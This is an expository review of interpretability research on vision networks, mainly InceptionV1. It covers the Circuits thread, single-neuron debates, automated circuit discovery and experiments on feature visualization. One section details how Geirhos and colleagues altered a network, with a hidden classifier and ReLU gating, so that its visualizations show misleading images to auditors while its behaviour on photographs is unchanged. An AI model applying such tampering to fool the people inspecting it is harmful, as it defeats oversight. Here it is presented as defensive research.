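"Zoom In" partly allows for population coding by treating features as directions, though it predicts that most of them will coincide with single neurons. A stricter population account gives individual neurons no special status, since rotating a layer's activity preserves its information.

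Standard comparisons between networks and brains can't establish whether individual artificial neurons resemble brain cells. Researchers often predict a brain cell's response from a weighted sum of thousands of artificial neurons. A good prediction shows that the network contains the right information, but it doesn't require any one neuron to resemble the cell.

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Meenakshi Khosla, Alex Williams, Josh McDermott and Nancy Kanwisher tested whether the tuning of individual neurons matters. They found that brains and convolutional networks consistently favour certain axes for representing sights and sounds, where an axis is the direction that one neuron measures. The axes of networks trained on natural inputs also matched those in the brain. This gives a reason to study single neurons, though it does not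 imply that each has a simple meaning.

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025), Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner looked instead for directions that many networks share. They compared networks with different architectures and training tasks, both with each other and with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The directions that recurred in the most networks were also the most similar to activity in human visual cortex. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal directions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

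This is broader evidence for universality than the mouse cells, because it covers many networks and doesn't depend on a feature someone picked out by eye. It is also less specific, because the shared directions need not correspond to anything like a curve detector, and ten directions can't capture the detail in InceptionV1's thousands of neurons. The number of directions may be small partly because of limits on what brain scans can measure.

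Williams gave a tutorial on ways to compare neural signals at the 2026 meeting of Cosyne, a large conference on computational neuroscience. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account, he said that the best method depends on the data and the question. Whether InceptionV1 resembles a brain therefore depends partly on whether the researcher compares cells, directions or overall information.

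### Could these methods explain a computer chip?

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording challenged the methods of neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the processor of an early games console, which engineers understand completely, and studied it as though it were a brain while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

When Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one game. A careless researcher might call one of these a Donkey Kong transistor, though it performs some basic operation that the other games don't need. Some transistors also had tuning curves for the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, despite having no direct role in controlling brightness. The methods revealed patterns in the data but did not lead to an account of how the chip processes information.

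This is a serious problem for any claim that relies on tuning curves or on removing a neuron, including the claim about InceptionV1's right-facing head-and-neck detector. Access to the wiring doesn't solve it on its own, because Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of the chip.

The curve circuit offers a better reply. The researchers derived an explanation of it from the weights, separately from its tuning curves, and the two agree. The explanation was also good enough for Olah to write an artificial version of the circuit. InceptionV1 is also an easier case than a processor because it applies the same weights to every image, whereas a processor reuses the same transistors for whatever program it is running. But polysemantic neurons bring back some of the difficulty, because what their activity means depends on what else is in the image.

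In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Kording raised a different doubt, that a network as a whole may have no short description even if researchers can explain each part correctly. Their example was the game of Go. People have long tried to condense good play into books of rules, with limited success, because a small set of rules always leaves out a lot of useful information.

Suppose a network relies on a million rules for a task, and the k-th most useful rule contributes in proportion to 1/k. The thousand most useful rules then provide only about 52 per cent of the total, so someone who knew only those rules would still be missing nearly half of what the network uses.

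Lillicrap and Kording suggested understanding such networks through how they learn. A programmer can specify an image classifier and its training in fewer than 100 lines of code, although the trained network has millions of weights. They thought the brain's rules of development and learning might likewise be simpler than the circuits they produce. They left open whether the brain is easier or harder to summarise than Go.

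The hand-written curve circuit shows that at least some parts of a network have short descriptions, largely because of symmetry. Nobody has shown that the features that distinguish a hundred breeds of dog have similarly short descriptions. Olah and colleagues accepted that statements about circuits cover much less than statements about a whole network. They hoped researchers could eventually break the larger statements down into smaller ones, but did not claim to have done so.

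### Different reasons for wanting to understand a network

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* traces much of the controversy over deep networks as brain models to different ideas of scientific progress. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko's *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial intelligence vs. neuroscience* (2022) makes a similar distinction. AI researchers generally want to know how a network's parts contribute to its output, while neuroscientists want those parts to correspond to something in the brain, such as an area or a feedback connection. A complete explanation of InceptionV1's dog-head circuit could therefore satisfy an AI researcher but be of little use to someone studying monkeys, because monkeys don't need to distinguish a hundred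 dog breeds.

Others emphasise what the fields share. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke describe the analysis of representations as a shared challenge. The essay by Olah and colleagues has appeared on the website of a Princeton course in neuroscience and psychology.

Olah made the case for working together in a keynote at Cosyne in 2026, when he was studying language models at Anthropic. He asked the audience to help, arguing that language models also have neurons and are easier to study than brains, so anyone who can't understand the models probably can't understand the brain either. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, written by a neuroscientist who attended, broadly accepted these points but said he had misjudged his listeners. The audience applauded an openly hostile question. Olah had spent part of the talk on the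 dangers of AI and the little time left to influence it, so the applause is weak evidence of what neuroscientists think of the work on InceptionV1. The attendee explained the reaction by saying that scientists mainly interested in intelligent systems have tended to move into AI research, while those who stayed in neuroscience want to understand animals and their brains.

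## How machine learning and vision researchers took up the work

In 2020 Olah presented the project in a tutorial on interpretability at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. His slides listed papers reporting neurons that track something meaningful, and four sceptical papers published before the thread. The disagreement didn't surprise Olah, because machine learning has no tradition of evaluating such claims.

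### The case against single neurons

One of the disputed neurons was in a language model that OpenAI had trained on product reviews. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported in 2017 that this "sentiment neuron" tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest re-examined it in a paper that Olah's slides date to 2017 and that appeared at a conference in 2019. The neuron did track sentiment, but they found that other neurons carried that information too. A classifier could label sentiment almost as well without the sentiment neuron, and 100 randomly chosen neurons worked better than the sentiment neuron alone.

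Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons with a clear preference matter more than others. They silenced neurons one at a time in three image classifiers, measured how much worse each network became, and compared the damage with the neuron's class selectivity:

`selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)`

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that responds to only one class scores 1. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost uncorrelated (0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. Networks that memorised random labels depended more on single neurons than networks that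 learned real patterns.

This is less damaging to the Circuits thread than it looks, because a good curve detector would have low class selectivity. If its average activity is 3 for clocks and 2 for everything else, it scores 0.2, however reliably it detects curves. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not examined selectivity for features. Ukita examined selectivity for orientation in 2018 and, according to Leavitt and Morcos's *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), found that silencing neurons with a strong preference for one angle harmed classification more than silencing those with a weak preference.

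Silencing one neuron at a time can also make useful neurons look unimportant, because if two neurons carry the same information, removing either does little damage. Leavitt and Morcos pointed to a 2018 experiment in which removing many neurons together suggested that selective neurons do help. Instead of removing neurons, they trained networks with an extra term that encouraged or discouraged selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) recounts that encouraging selectivity made networks more robust to deliberate attacks, while discouraging it made them more robust to natural changes in the images. The paper itself found that class selectivity matters for learning early in training.

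Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) challenged the idea that convolutional neural networks recognise objects mainly by shape in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard classifier, ResNet-50, labelled that image an Indian elephant with 63.9 per cent probability, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan. People usually classify such images by shape. The same architecture learned to rely on shape when the researchers trained it on a version of ImageNet with altered textures.

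A network can contain curve detectors and still decide mostly by texture, so finding a well-understood shape detector is not enough to infer that shape drives the final answer. The Circuits researchers measured what their curve neurons respond to, but not how much those neurons help the network tell one class from another.

The fourth paper dealt with adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the changes exploit real patterns in the data. For a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst small change δ to each image:

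```
useful:           E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ > 0
robustly useful:  E[ min_δ  y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ > 0
```

Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that a trained network misclassified them, labeled each photograph with that wrong class, and trained a new network on them. The labels looked like mistakes to people, but the new network still classified ordinary photographs well, so the changes must have carried information about the classes.

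Of the four papers, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that researchers can understand a network's features. A network may depend on a pattern that people can't see, so someone who looks at photographs or optimized images may miss it. Later work has narrowed the finding. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that these fragile features are much less useful to networks that learn without labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use such features from those that exploit a blind spot in one particular network.

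### Labelling neurons automatically

Researchers who thought single neurons were meaningful had measurements too. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a large set of images in which people had outlined colours, textures, materials, parts and objects. For each neuron k, a program marks the regions M_k where the neuron's activity is in its top 0.5 per cent. It then compares them with the outlines L_c of each concept c:

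`IoU(k, c) = |M_k ∩ L_c| / |M_k ∪ L_c|`

The neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this overlap exceeds 0.04. That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when about 8 per cent of each lies within the other.

Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's activity, which mixes the neurons but preserves the information, and found far fewer detectors in the rotated layer. This is evidence that individual neurons are better units of analysis than arbitrary directions, as the Circuits researchers assumed when they began with neurons.

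Network dissection covers a whole network quickly and gives a number that other researchers can reproduce, but it can find only the concepts on its list and doesn't explain how the network computes them. The Circuits researchers could discover unlisted features, such as high-low frequency detectors, and trace them through the weights, but they needed far more human effort for each neuron.

### How the group presented its work

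People could use Distill's Slack channel to propose articles for the thread. The existing authors decided which to include, with an uninvolved editor to settle any disagreements. The journal called the format an experiment that might turn out great or terrible. Apart from Nolan and Hawes's comment on branches, the planned expert commentary does not seem to have appeared, and none of the sceptics on Olah's list took part in the thread.

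At CVPR, Olah invited other researchers to join. By then, about ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects and had several unpublished drafts. To scale up the work, he suggested looking for a hierarchy that groups small circuits into larger ones, or studying only the differences between a new network and one that researchers already understood.

Published reactions from vision researchers at the time are scarce. A writer for the machine learning newsletter Dynamically Typed called "Zoom In" "fascinating", considered the evidence for features and circuits substantive, and was most interested in the proposal to treat interpretability as a natural science. Deep learning researchers tended to want benchmarks for interpretability methods, and those who studied how people use computers wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues wanted falsifiable claims about a particular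 network.

Rohin Shah examined the images in *Weight Banding* for the Alignment Newsletter and doubted that removing the final pooling step had eliminated the stripes in ResNet50. He thought they were still there but weaker.

The scarcity may partly reflect how divided the field was. The same issue of the newsletter covered Peter Hase and Owen Shen's review of 70 interpretability papers. They found that work at vision, language and general machine learning conferences formed three clusters that mostly did not cite each other. The Circuits thread appeared in a journal outside all three clusters.

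Later citations show the Circuits thread's influence more clearly than early reactions do, though they often treat it as a starting point to improve on. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) credits Olah and colleagues with the original definition of a circuit, and notes that the term now covers almost any selection of a network's components and connections. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) describes the early approach as largely manual and impractical for large models.

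### Cutting a network down to one neuron's circuit

The first of these improvements came from vision scientists in Harvard's psychology department. In *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) took the Circuits thread as their template but noticed that a diagram of a car detector with inputs from wheel, window and car-body detectors leaves out all the neuron's other connections. They asked what justified leaving these out, and how much of the neuron's behaviour the remaining connections could reproduce.

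Their algorithm works on the small grids of weights that connect one neuron to another:

1. Choose a target neuron and show the network 2,000 ImageNet photographs.
2. Score every grid of weights that leads to the target, directly or through other neurons.
3. Keep the grids with the highest total scores and set the rest to zero, without retraining.
4. Compare the target's responses before and after.

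The score that worked best combines the activity a that a grid produces with its effect on the target's response f:

`score = average over positions of |a · ∂f/∂a|`

A large weight can still get a low score if it mainly affects other neurons. Leaving out retraining matters because a retrained network could learn a new route to the same response, which would not explain how the original network produced it.

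Hamblin and colleagues tested this on 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, including InceptionV1. Choosing grids by these scores preserved the neurons' responses better than choosing those with the largest weights. They then pruned the circuits of all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers of a version of AlexNet trained to have few strong weights. With half of the relevant grids removed, every neuron's responses still correlated above 0.99 with the originals. When more were removed, the results varied widely, but a few neurons' responses were preserved with only 0.1 per cent of their grids.

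One neuron in ordinary AlexNet had 12,864 grids leading to it, and 13 were enough to reproduce its responses closely. It was clear from those 13 that the neuron mostly detected a magenta dot to the right of centre, although its feature visualization looked much more complicated. The curve circuit lacked this kind of test, which measures what the discarded weights contribute. The neurons were a random sample, however, so the results don't establish how small the curve circuit could be.

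The method can also search for a circuit that preserves a neuron's response to only some images. Hamblin and colleagues applied it to a polysemantic neuron that responded to terriers and to metal cylinders. The circuits for the two responses shared their first-layer grids and diverged after that. When the researchers split the same images at random, the two circuits were nearly identical. If terriers and cylinders had some hidden visual property in common that the neuron detected, a circuit that preserved one response should have preserved the other. The result therefore supports the explanation in "Zoom In" that such neurons combine unrelated features, though the network's sparse training may have made the circuits easier to separate.

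### Finding the car circuit again

In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested whether a program could recover a circuit people had found by hand. They gave it 100 photographs of cars and had it look for the five most important neurons in each of three layers of InceptionV1. The program multiplied the earlier neuron's activity by its effect on the later one for every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. It then revised its selection, layer by layer, until the chosen neurons were those most strongly connected to one another.

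The program found the car detector 4c:447 and all three mixed4b neurons that Olah and colleagues had linked to it. Five random picks from the 512 neurons in mixed4b would include those three about once in two million attempts. The match is less surprising because the program looks for neurons active on photographs of cars, but it still confirms that the connections between these neurons matter on real images. The program also found car neurons missing from the original diagram.

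A second experiment by Rajaram and colleagues was less favourable to the original approach. They retrained InceptionV1 on images that each combined two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, then tried to disable the circuit for one object. Disabling the neurons their program had chosen removed that object from the network's answers, but disabling the neurons with the largest weights, or neurons chosen at random, had a negligible effect. This doesn't test the Circuits researchers' whole procedure, because they also looked at what each neuron responded to, but it suggests that a large weight doesn't prove that a connection matters.

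*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) separates a polysemantic neuron's meanings by splitting the neuron according to the circuits that activate it. Kwon and colleagues look for the many circuits that a single photograph activates. They start from neurons that respond unusually strongly to the photograph, then follow a connection if silencing the earlier neuron weakens the later one's response and the sets of photographs that most activate the two neurons overlap. For a picture of a scoreboard, they found 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock. Their method discards inhibition, though, which played a large part in the curve and dog-head circuits.

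### How much of a network one class needs

Recent work more often starts from one of the network's output classes than from a neuron. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) extended the Harvard method to all 1,000 of AlexNet's classes. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) selected neurons in ResNet-101, and *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) selected connections in vision transformers.

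| Work | Network | Share kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrade and colleagues | AlexNet | 5% of connections (median) | 85% of the full network's score on their measure |
| Anani and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 34% of neurons | 95% accuracy, against 78% for the full network |
| Żukowska and colleagues | ViT-B | Under 10% of connections | Near-perfect accuracy |

A fragment of ResNet-101 scores higher than the whole network partly because Anani and colleagues test each class's circuit only on images of that class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every photograph would get a perfect score for crocodiles. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the full network's accuracy was 7 per cent and the circuits' was 94 per cent, but this can't mean that the circuits are better classifiers. Żukowska and colleagues also report accuracy on the target class. The correlation that Hamblin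 and colleagues used is more demanding in this respect, since the circuit must be inactive whenever the original neuron is.

Żukowska and colleagues have better evidence, because they intervened on the model. They looked for the connections in OpenCLIP that let written words override the rest of an image, the weakness that led CLIP to mistake an apple for an iPod. Suppressing the signal along these connections reduced the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

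Automation has also shown that a circuit depends on the images used to find it, a problem that a single hand-drawn diagram could not reveal. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated their search with different photographs of the same class, the overlap between the two sets of connections was 0.6 to 0.8. Circuits of equal size with that overlap share 75 to 89 per cent of their connections.

Anani and colleagues treat such differences as errors to remove. They repeat the search 1,000 times, each time deleting every image with probability p = 0.6, and keep only neurons that the search selects consistently enough to pass a threshold of τ = 0.95. The number of changes to the image set that provably cannot alter the decision about a neuron, with 99.9 per cent confidence, is

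`r = ⌊ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p ⌋ = ⌊ 1.17 ⌋ = 1`

so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one image. In the circuit for digital watches, the neurons that failed the test mostly responded to hands and wrists, which often appear with watches but are not part of them.

Żukowska and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Certified Circuits*, think instead that the variation arises because the network has several overlapping routes to the same answer. In their view, a search should produce a range of plausible circuits rather than a single correct one. Both explanations could be partly true. If the network does have overlapping routes, a consistent circuit may still omit some that the network uses.

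The parts of these circuits have also changed. The circuits in "Zoom In" connected features that a person could interpret, whereas those of Żukowska and colleagues connect whole attention heads, which move information between parts of the image, and blocks containing thousands of neurons. Żukowska and colleagues identify which route matters for recognising a corgi but not what each part of it detects, and they propose studying the neurons within those parts next.

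## Experiments on how well feature visualizations explain neurons

The Circuits thread used feature visualizations both as names for neurons in its diagrams and as evidence. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that an optimized image "establishes a causal link". They considered a visualization combined with dataset examples a strong argument on its own.

In 2020, researchers in Tübingen began measuring whether feature visualizations help people predict the behaviour of neurons in the middle of a network, which nobody had done before. Their results bear on three different claims: that visualizations help people, that they show what causes a neuron to respond, and that they reveal how the neuron behaves on ordinary images.

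### Picking the photograph a neuron prefers

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs, one that strongly activated a certain InceptionV1 neuron and one that activated it very little. Participants had to pick the one that strongly activated the neuron. To help them choose, they also saw reference images for that neuron, which were either feature visualizations or other photographs. The main version used nine reference images that activated the neuron most and nine that activated it least.

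The researchers ran one experiment with 10 people and another with 23. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Reference images | Correct with visualizations | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine most and nine least activating, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine most and nine least activating, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One most activating, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Participants in the first experiment did little better than chance without reference images, so visualizations do help people. But photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. In the first experiment, participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

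Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. It also mattered little whether the researchers chose neurons at random or used ones picked for being easy to interpret, mostly from the 2017 appendix to *Feature Visualization*. This is mildly reassuring about published images, although a comparison based on ten people could easily miss a modest difference.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs, but Borowski and colleagues argued that this is the right test because people mainly want to know how a network handles natural images. A more serious limitation is that participants could succeed without knowing what causes the neuron to respond. If a neuron detects snouts and all the reference photographs show dogs, someone who thinks it detects whole dogs will still choose correctly. Olah had recommended feature visualization for telling whether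 a neuron detects dog heads or snouts, and this experiment could not show whether it works for that purpose.

### Predicting the effect of hiding something

Comments from reviewers and audiences led the group to design a test of causal understanding. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. One copy had the square where covering the image reduced the neuron's activity most, and the other had it where covering the image reduced the activity least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to a dog's eye should expect covering the eye to reduce its activity more than covering the tail.

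The experiment used InceptionV1 neurons from nine layers and five groups of 50 online workers:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Feature visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. A recent survey of interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines the usefulness of an explanation as the improvement it makes to people's predictions:

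`utility = P(correct | explanation) − P(correct | no explanation)`

By this measure, feature visualizations added about seven percentage points here, compared with roughly 30 in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues. Two simple rules that ignored the neuron reached 63 per cent. One was to choose the copy whose square hid less of the main object, and the other was to choose the copy whose square covered the plainer area.

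Two of the authors took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. The task itself may explain part of the low scores. The blurred photographs showed which patch mattered most in each reference image, yet they helped no more than the other images. Zimmermann and colleagues also averaged a neuron's activity over the whole image, so covering one patch could leave much of the response intact. People tended to do better when the two copies differed more in how strongly they activated the neuron.

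The result is evidence against the idea that people understand what causes a neuron's activity better from visualizations than from photographs. It does not refute the narrower statement in "Zoom In", which was about the neuron rather than the viewer. Optimization does change the image in ways that raise the neuron's activity, but a person still has to work out which of the image's many details matter.

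### Newer and larger networks

Both experiments used InceptionV1, the network for which researchers had developed most of the visualization techniques. Larger networks could be easier to interpret, because they have room to give more features their own neurons. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) by repeating, on nine networks, the task of choosing between two photographs. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

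For each network, at least 63 online workers judged 84 randomly chosen neurons. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Photographs helped more than feature visualizations in every network where the researchers compared the two. The researchers did not test visualizations for vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make them.

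The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images. Instead of the most activating photograph in ImageNet, they used one that still activated the neuron more than about 99 per cent of the others did, and they made a similar change at the low end of the neuron's activity. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were visualizations.

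This result is probably the strongest evidence against using feature visualizations to name neurons. If a visualization helps people identify the photograph that activates a neuron most, but not others that also activate it strongly, it describes only a small part of what the neuron does. But the researchers did not repeat the harder test on InceptionV1, so the size of the drop there is unknown.

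The comparison between networks has since become less certain. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with two of the networks but replaced the most activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of each neuron's range. People still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, although these photographs should have been almost useless. They could use the least activating images to work out what did not activate the neuron.

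In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent. Relative to the new baselines, however, ViT-B/32 is ahead by three or four percentage points, so the 2023 scores don't reliably rank the networks. They still give no sign that size alone makes neurons easy to interpret, and the difference in baselines doesn't explain why photographs worked better than visualizations within the same network.

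### Building a network with misleading visualizations

People might struggle to interpret an accurate visualization. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked instead whether the visualization itself can be wrong. They altered InceptionV1 so that the visualization of a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs shows something else, such as a donut.

Let F be the activity of the original feather neuron and D that of a neuron for donuts. The alteration has four steps:

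1. Train a classifier E that examines the input image and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a feature visualization. This is easy because the optimization starts from noise and never looks like a photograph.
2. Add a neuron B that copies D, but only when E is 0.
3. Add a neuron C that copies F, but only when E is 1.
4. Add the two together in a neuron A, which takes the place of the feather neuron.

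With a very large constant k, ordinary ReLU neurons can do this:

```
B = max(0, D − k·E)
C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))
A = max(0, B + C)
```

Here is an example with invented activities and k = 1,000:

| Input | E | D | F | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 2 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Photograph of a donut | 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Noise at the start of optimization | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

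On photographs, A behaves like the feather neuron. During optimization, only changes in D affect A, so a program that adjusts the pixels to increase A will produce an image of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every neuron in InceptionV1's last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a neuron tuned to a fixed pattern.

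A second method needs no classifier, because a feature visualization usually activates a neuron far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added neurons to ResNet-50 that were inactive for all the training images and became active only when activations exceeded the range those images produced. All 512 neurons in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, while the network's accuracy did not change.

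These experiments show that an auditor should not rely on visualizations of a network that someone else trained and might have tampered with. They don't suggest that InceptionV1 contains such a hidden circuit, and Geirhos and colleagues presented them mainly as a proof of concept. The Circuits thread usually checked dataset examples and weights as well, which would have a good chance of exposing the trick. The dataset examples for A would show feathers, and its incoming weights would lead back to an odd classifier with enormous influence. But Geirhos and colleagues noted that other researchers have since found ways to manipulate dataset examples too.

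### How an unaltered network processes the images

To test ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues compared how InceptionV1 processes photographs and visualizations. They used the neurons in its last layer because each one stands for a known class. If the visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

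For each layer, they measured the correlation between the activity produced by two images. Let `s_same` be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, `s_diff` that between photographs of different classes, and `s_vis` that between a class's photographs and its visualization. The result is easier to read on a scale where 1 means that the visualization is as similar as another photograph of the class, and 0 means that it is no more similar than a photograph of something else:

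`similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)`

Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the value was around 0. In those layers, a visualization of a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than to photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence supports this for the class neurons they examined, but it is weaker for neurons such as the curve detectors. A class neuron is many layers from the pixels, so an optimized image could activate it through an unusual path in the network, whereas a curve detector in mixed3b has only a few layers before it. The comparison also covers all the activity in a layer, including activity that does not influence the neuron. They chose the last layer because no one has correct labels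 for what neurons in the middle layers detect.

At least one misleading visualization comes from a middle layer of an unaltered network. The visualization for one AlexNet neuron was a complicated image, but Hamblin and colleagues traced the neuron's response to a magenta dot.

### The limits of knowing a maximum

Better optimization can't fully solve the problem, because a feature visualization shows only where a neuron's activity is highest. For example, two neurons might each take a single number between 0 and 1 as input, with activity that rises from 0 at an input of 0 to 1 at an input of 1. The first stays close to 0 until the input is almost 1, then rises sharply, while the second rises almost to 1 straight away and then increases slowly. Their visualizations are identical, even though at an input of 0.5 the first is nearly inactive and the second is close to its maximum.

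Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. They supposed that someone knows the images x_max and x_min that activate a neuron most and least, along with the activities f_max and f_min. Without any further information, that person can always guess the midpoint between the two activities, and the error for a new image will be at most

`(f_max − f_min) / 2`

The theorem states that no method of interpreting the visualizations can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any neuron, there is another with the same visualizations for which the method's error is at least this large on some image. The theorem also rules out a guaranteed correct answer to the simpler question of whether a new image's activity is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the neuron's function is made of straight pieces, as in a ReLU network, does not help. The guarantees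 require much stronger assumptions, such as that the function is a straight line with a single input. The simpler question can also be answered if the activity is known to change slowly enough from one image to another.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that trained neurons usually behave this way, and people in the Tübingen experiments predicted better than chance. A finite set of photographs can't provide such a guarantee for an arbitrary function either. The theorem rules out the argument that a visualization is sufficient on its own because the optimization found the best possible image. It leaves open what someone can learn by also examining the weights, because the proof excludes that kind of additional knowledge about the function.

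### What remains without the visualizations

Geirhos and colleagues recommended using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining them with other methods. The Circuits researchers can reply that they already combined methods. In "Zoom In", feature visualization was the first of seven arguments for the curve detectors. The others were dataset examples, drawn images, joint tuning curves, the weights into the neurons, the way later neurons use them, and the hand-written network.

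The reply is convincing for curves. The tests with labelled photographs, drawn arcs and rotated images all measure how the neurons respond without using an optimized image, and the hand-written network is independent evidence that the proposed algorithm can work. Researchers can also trace the circuit back to the first layer, so reading its weights depends less on visualizations.

The claim that curve detectors have no second function loses some support, because it relied partly on the fact that visualizations of these neurons showed only curves. Olah and colleagues had acknowledged that their arguments did not fully rule out a rare second kind of image that activates the neurons.

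The reply is weaker for the dog-head detectors. The case for them depends mainly on the weights between neurons for snouts, eyes and fur, and the researchers identified those neurons largely from visualizations and photographs. Olah's brief report on removing a right-facing detector is separate evidence. The car detector has better support because the program by Rajaram and colleagues found it and its inputs again using photographs and the network's activity.

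The criticism matters most for the many neurons that never had an article of their own or a circuit diagram, including most of those in the survey of early vision. For these neurons, a visualization and some photographs may be most of the available evidence.

### Better images and automatic tests

Later researchers tried to make the images more natural. An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position, or phase. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, a method that keeps the strengths fixed at values typical of photographs and optimizes only the phases. This prevents the program from filling the image with unnaturally fine patterns.

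*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses photographs, or patches of photographs, that activate the neuron. Instead of maximizing the neuron's activity, it optimizes an image so that the activities in selected earlier layers are distributed similarly to those the photographs produce. To compare two sets of activities, it sorts both and takes the average squared difference. For example, if a channel has activities of 1, 5 and 2 in the new image and 4, 0 and 3 in a photograph, the sorted lists are 1, 2, 5 and 0, 3, 4, and the average squared difference is 1. A pattern repeated all over the image would produce too many high values, so the method discourages it.

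Görgün and colleagues report that people found VITAL's images easier to understand than earlier visualizations. However, VITAL loses some of the independence from photographs that made feature visualization attractive. If birds usually appear on grass, an image matched to photographs of beaks may also include grass. To reduce this problem, the researchers give more weight to activity that contributes to the chosen neuron. VITAL should also do better on Geirhos and colleagues' similarity test almost by design, at least in the layers it matches, so a good score would be weak evidence that people can rely on the image.

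Another approach avoids both kinds of image. The method in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* starts with a blank white picture, switches on a feature, and has a language model describe the effect. Because the picture is empty, it contains nothing that could accompany the feature by coincidence.

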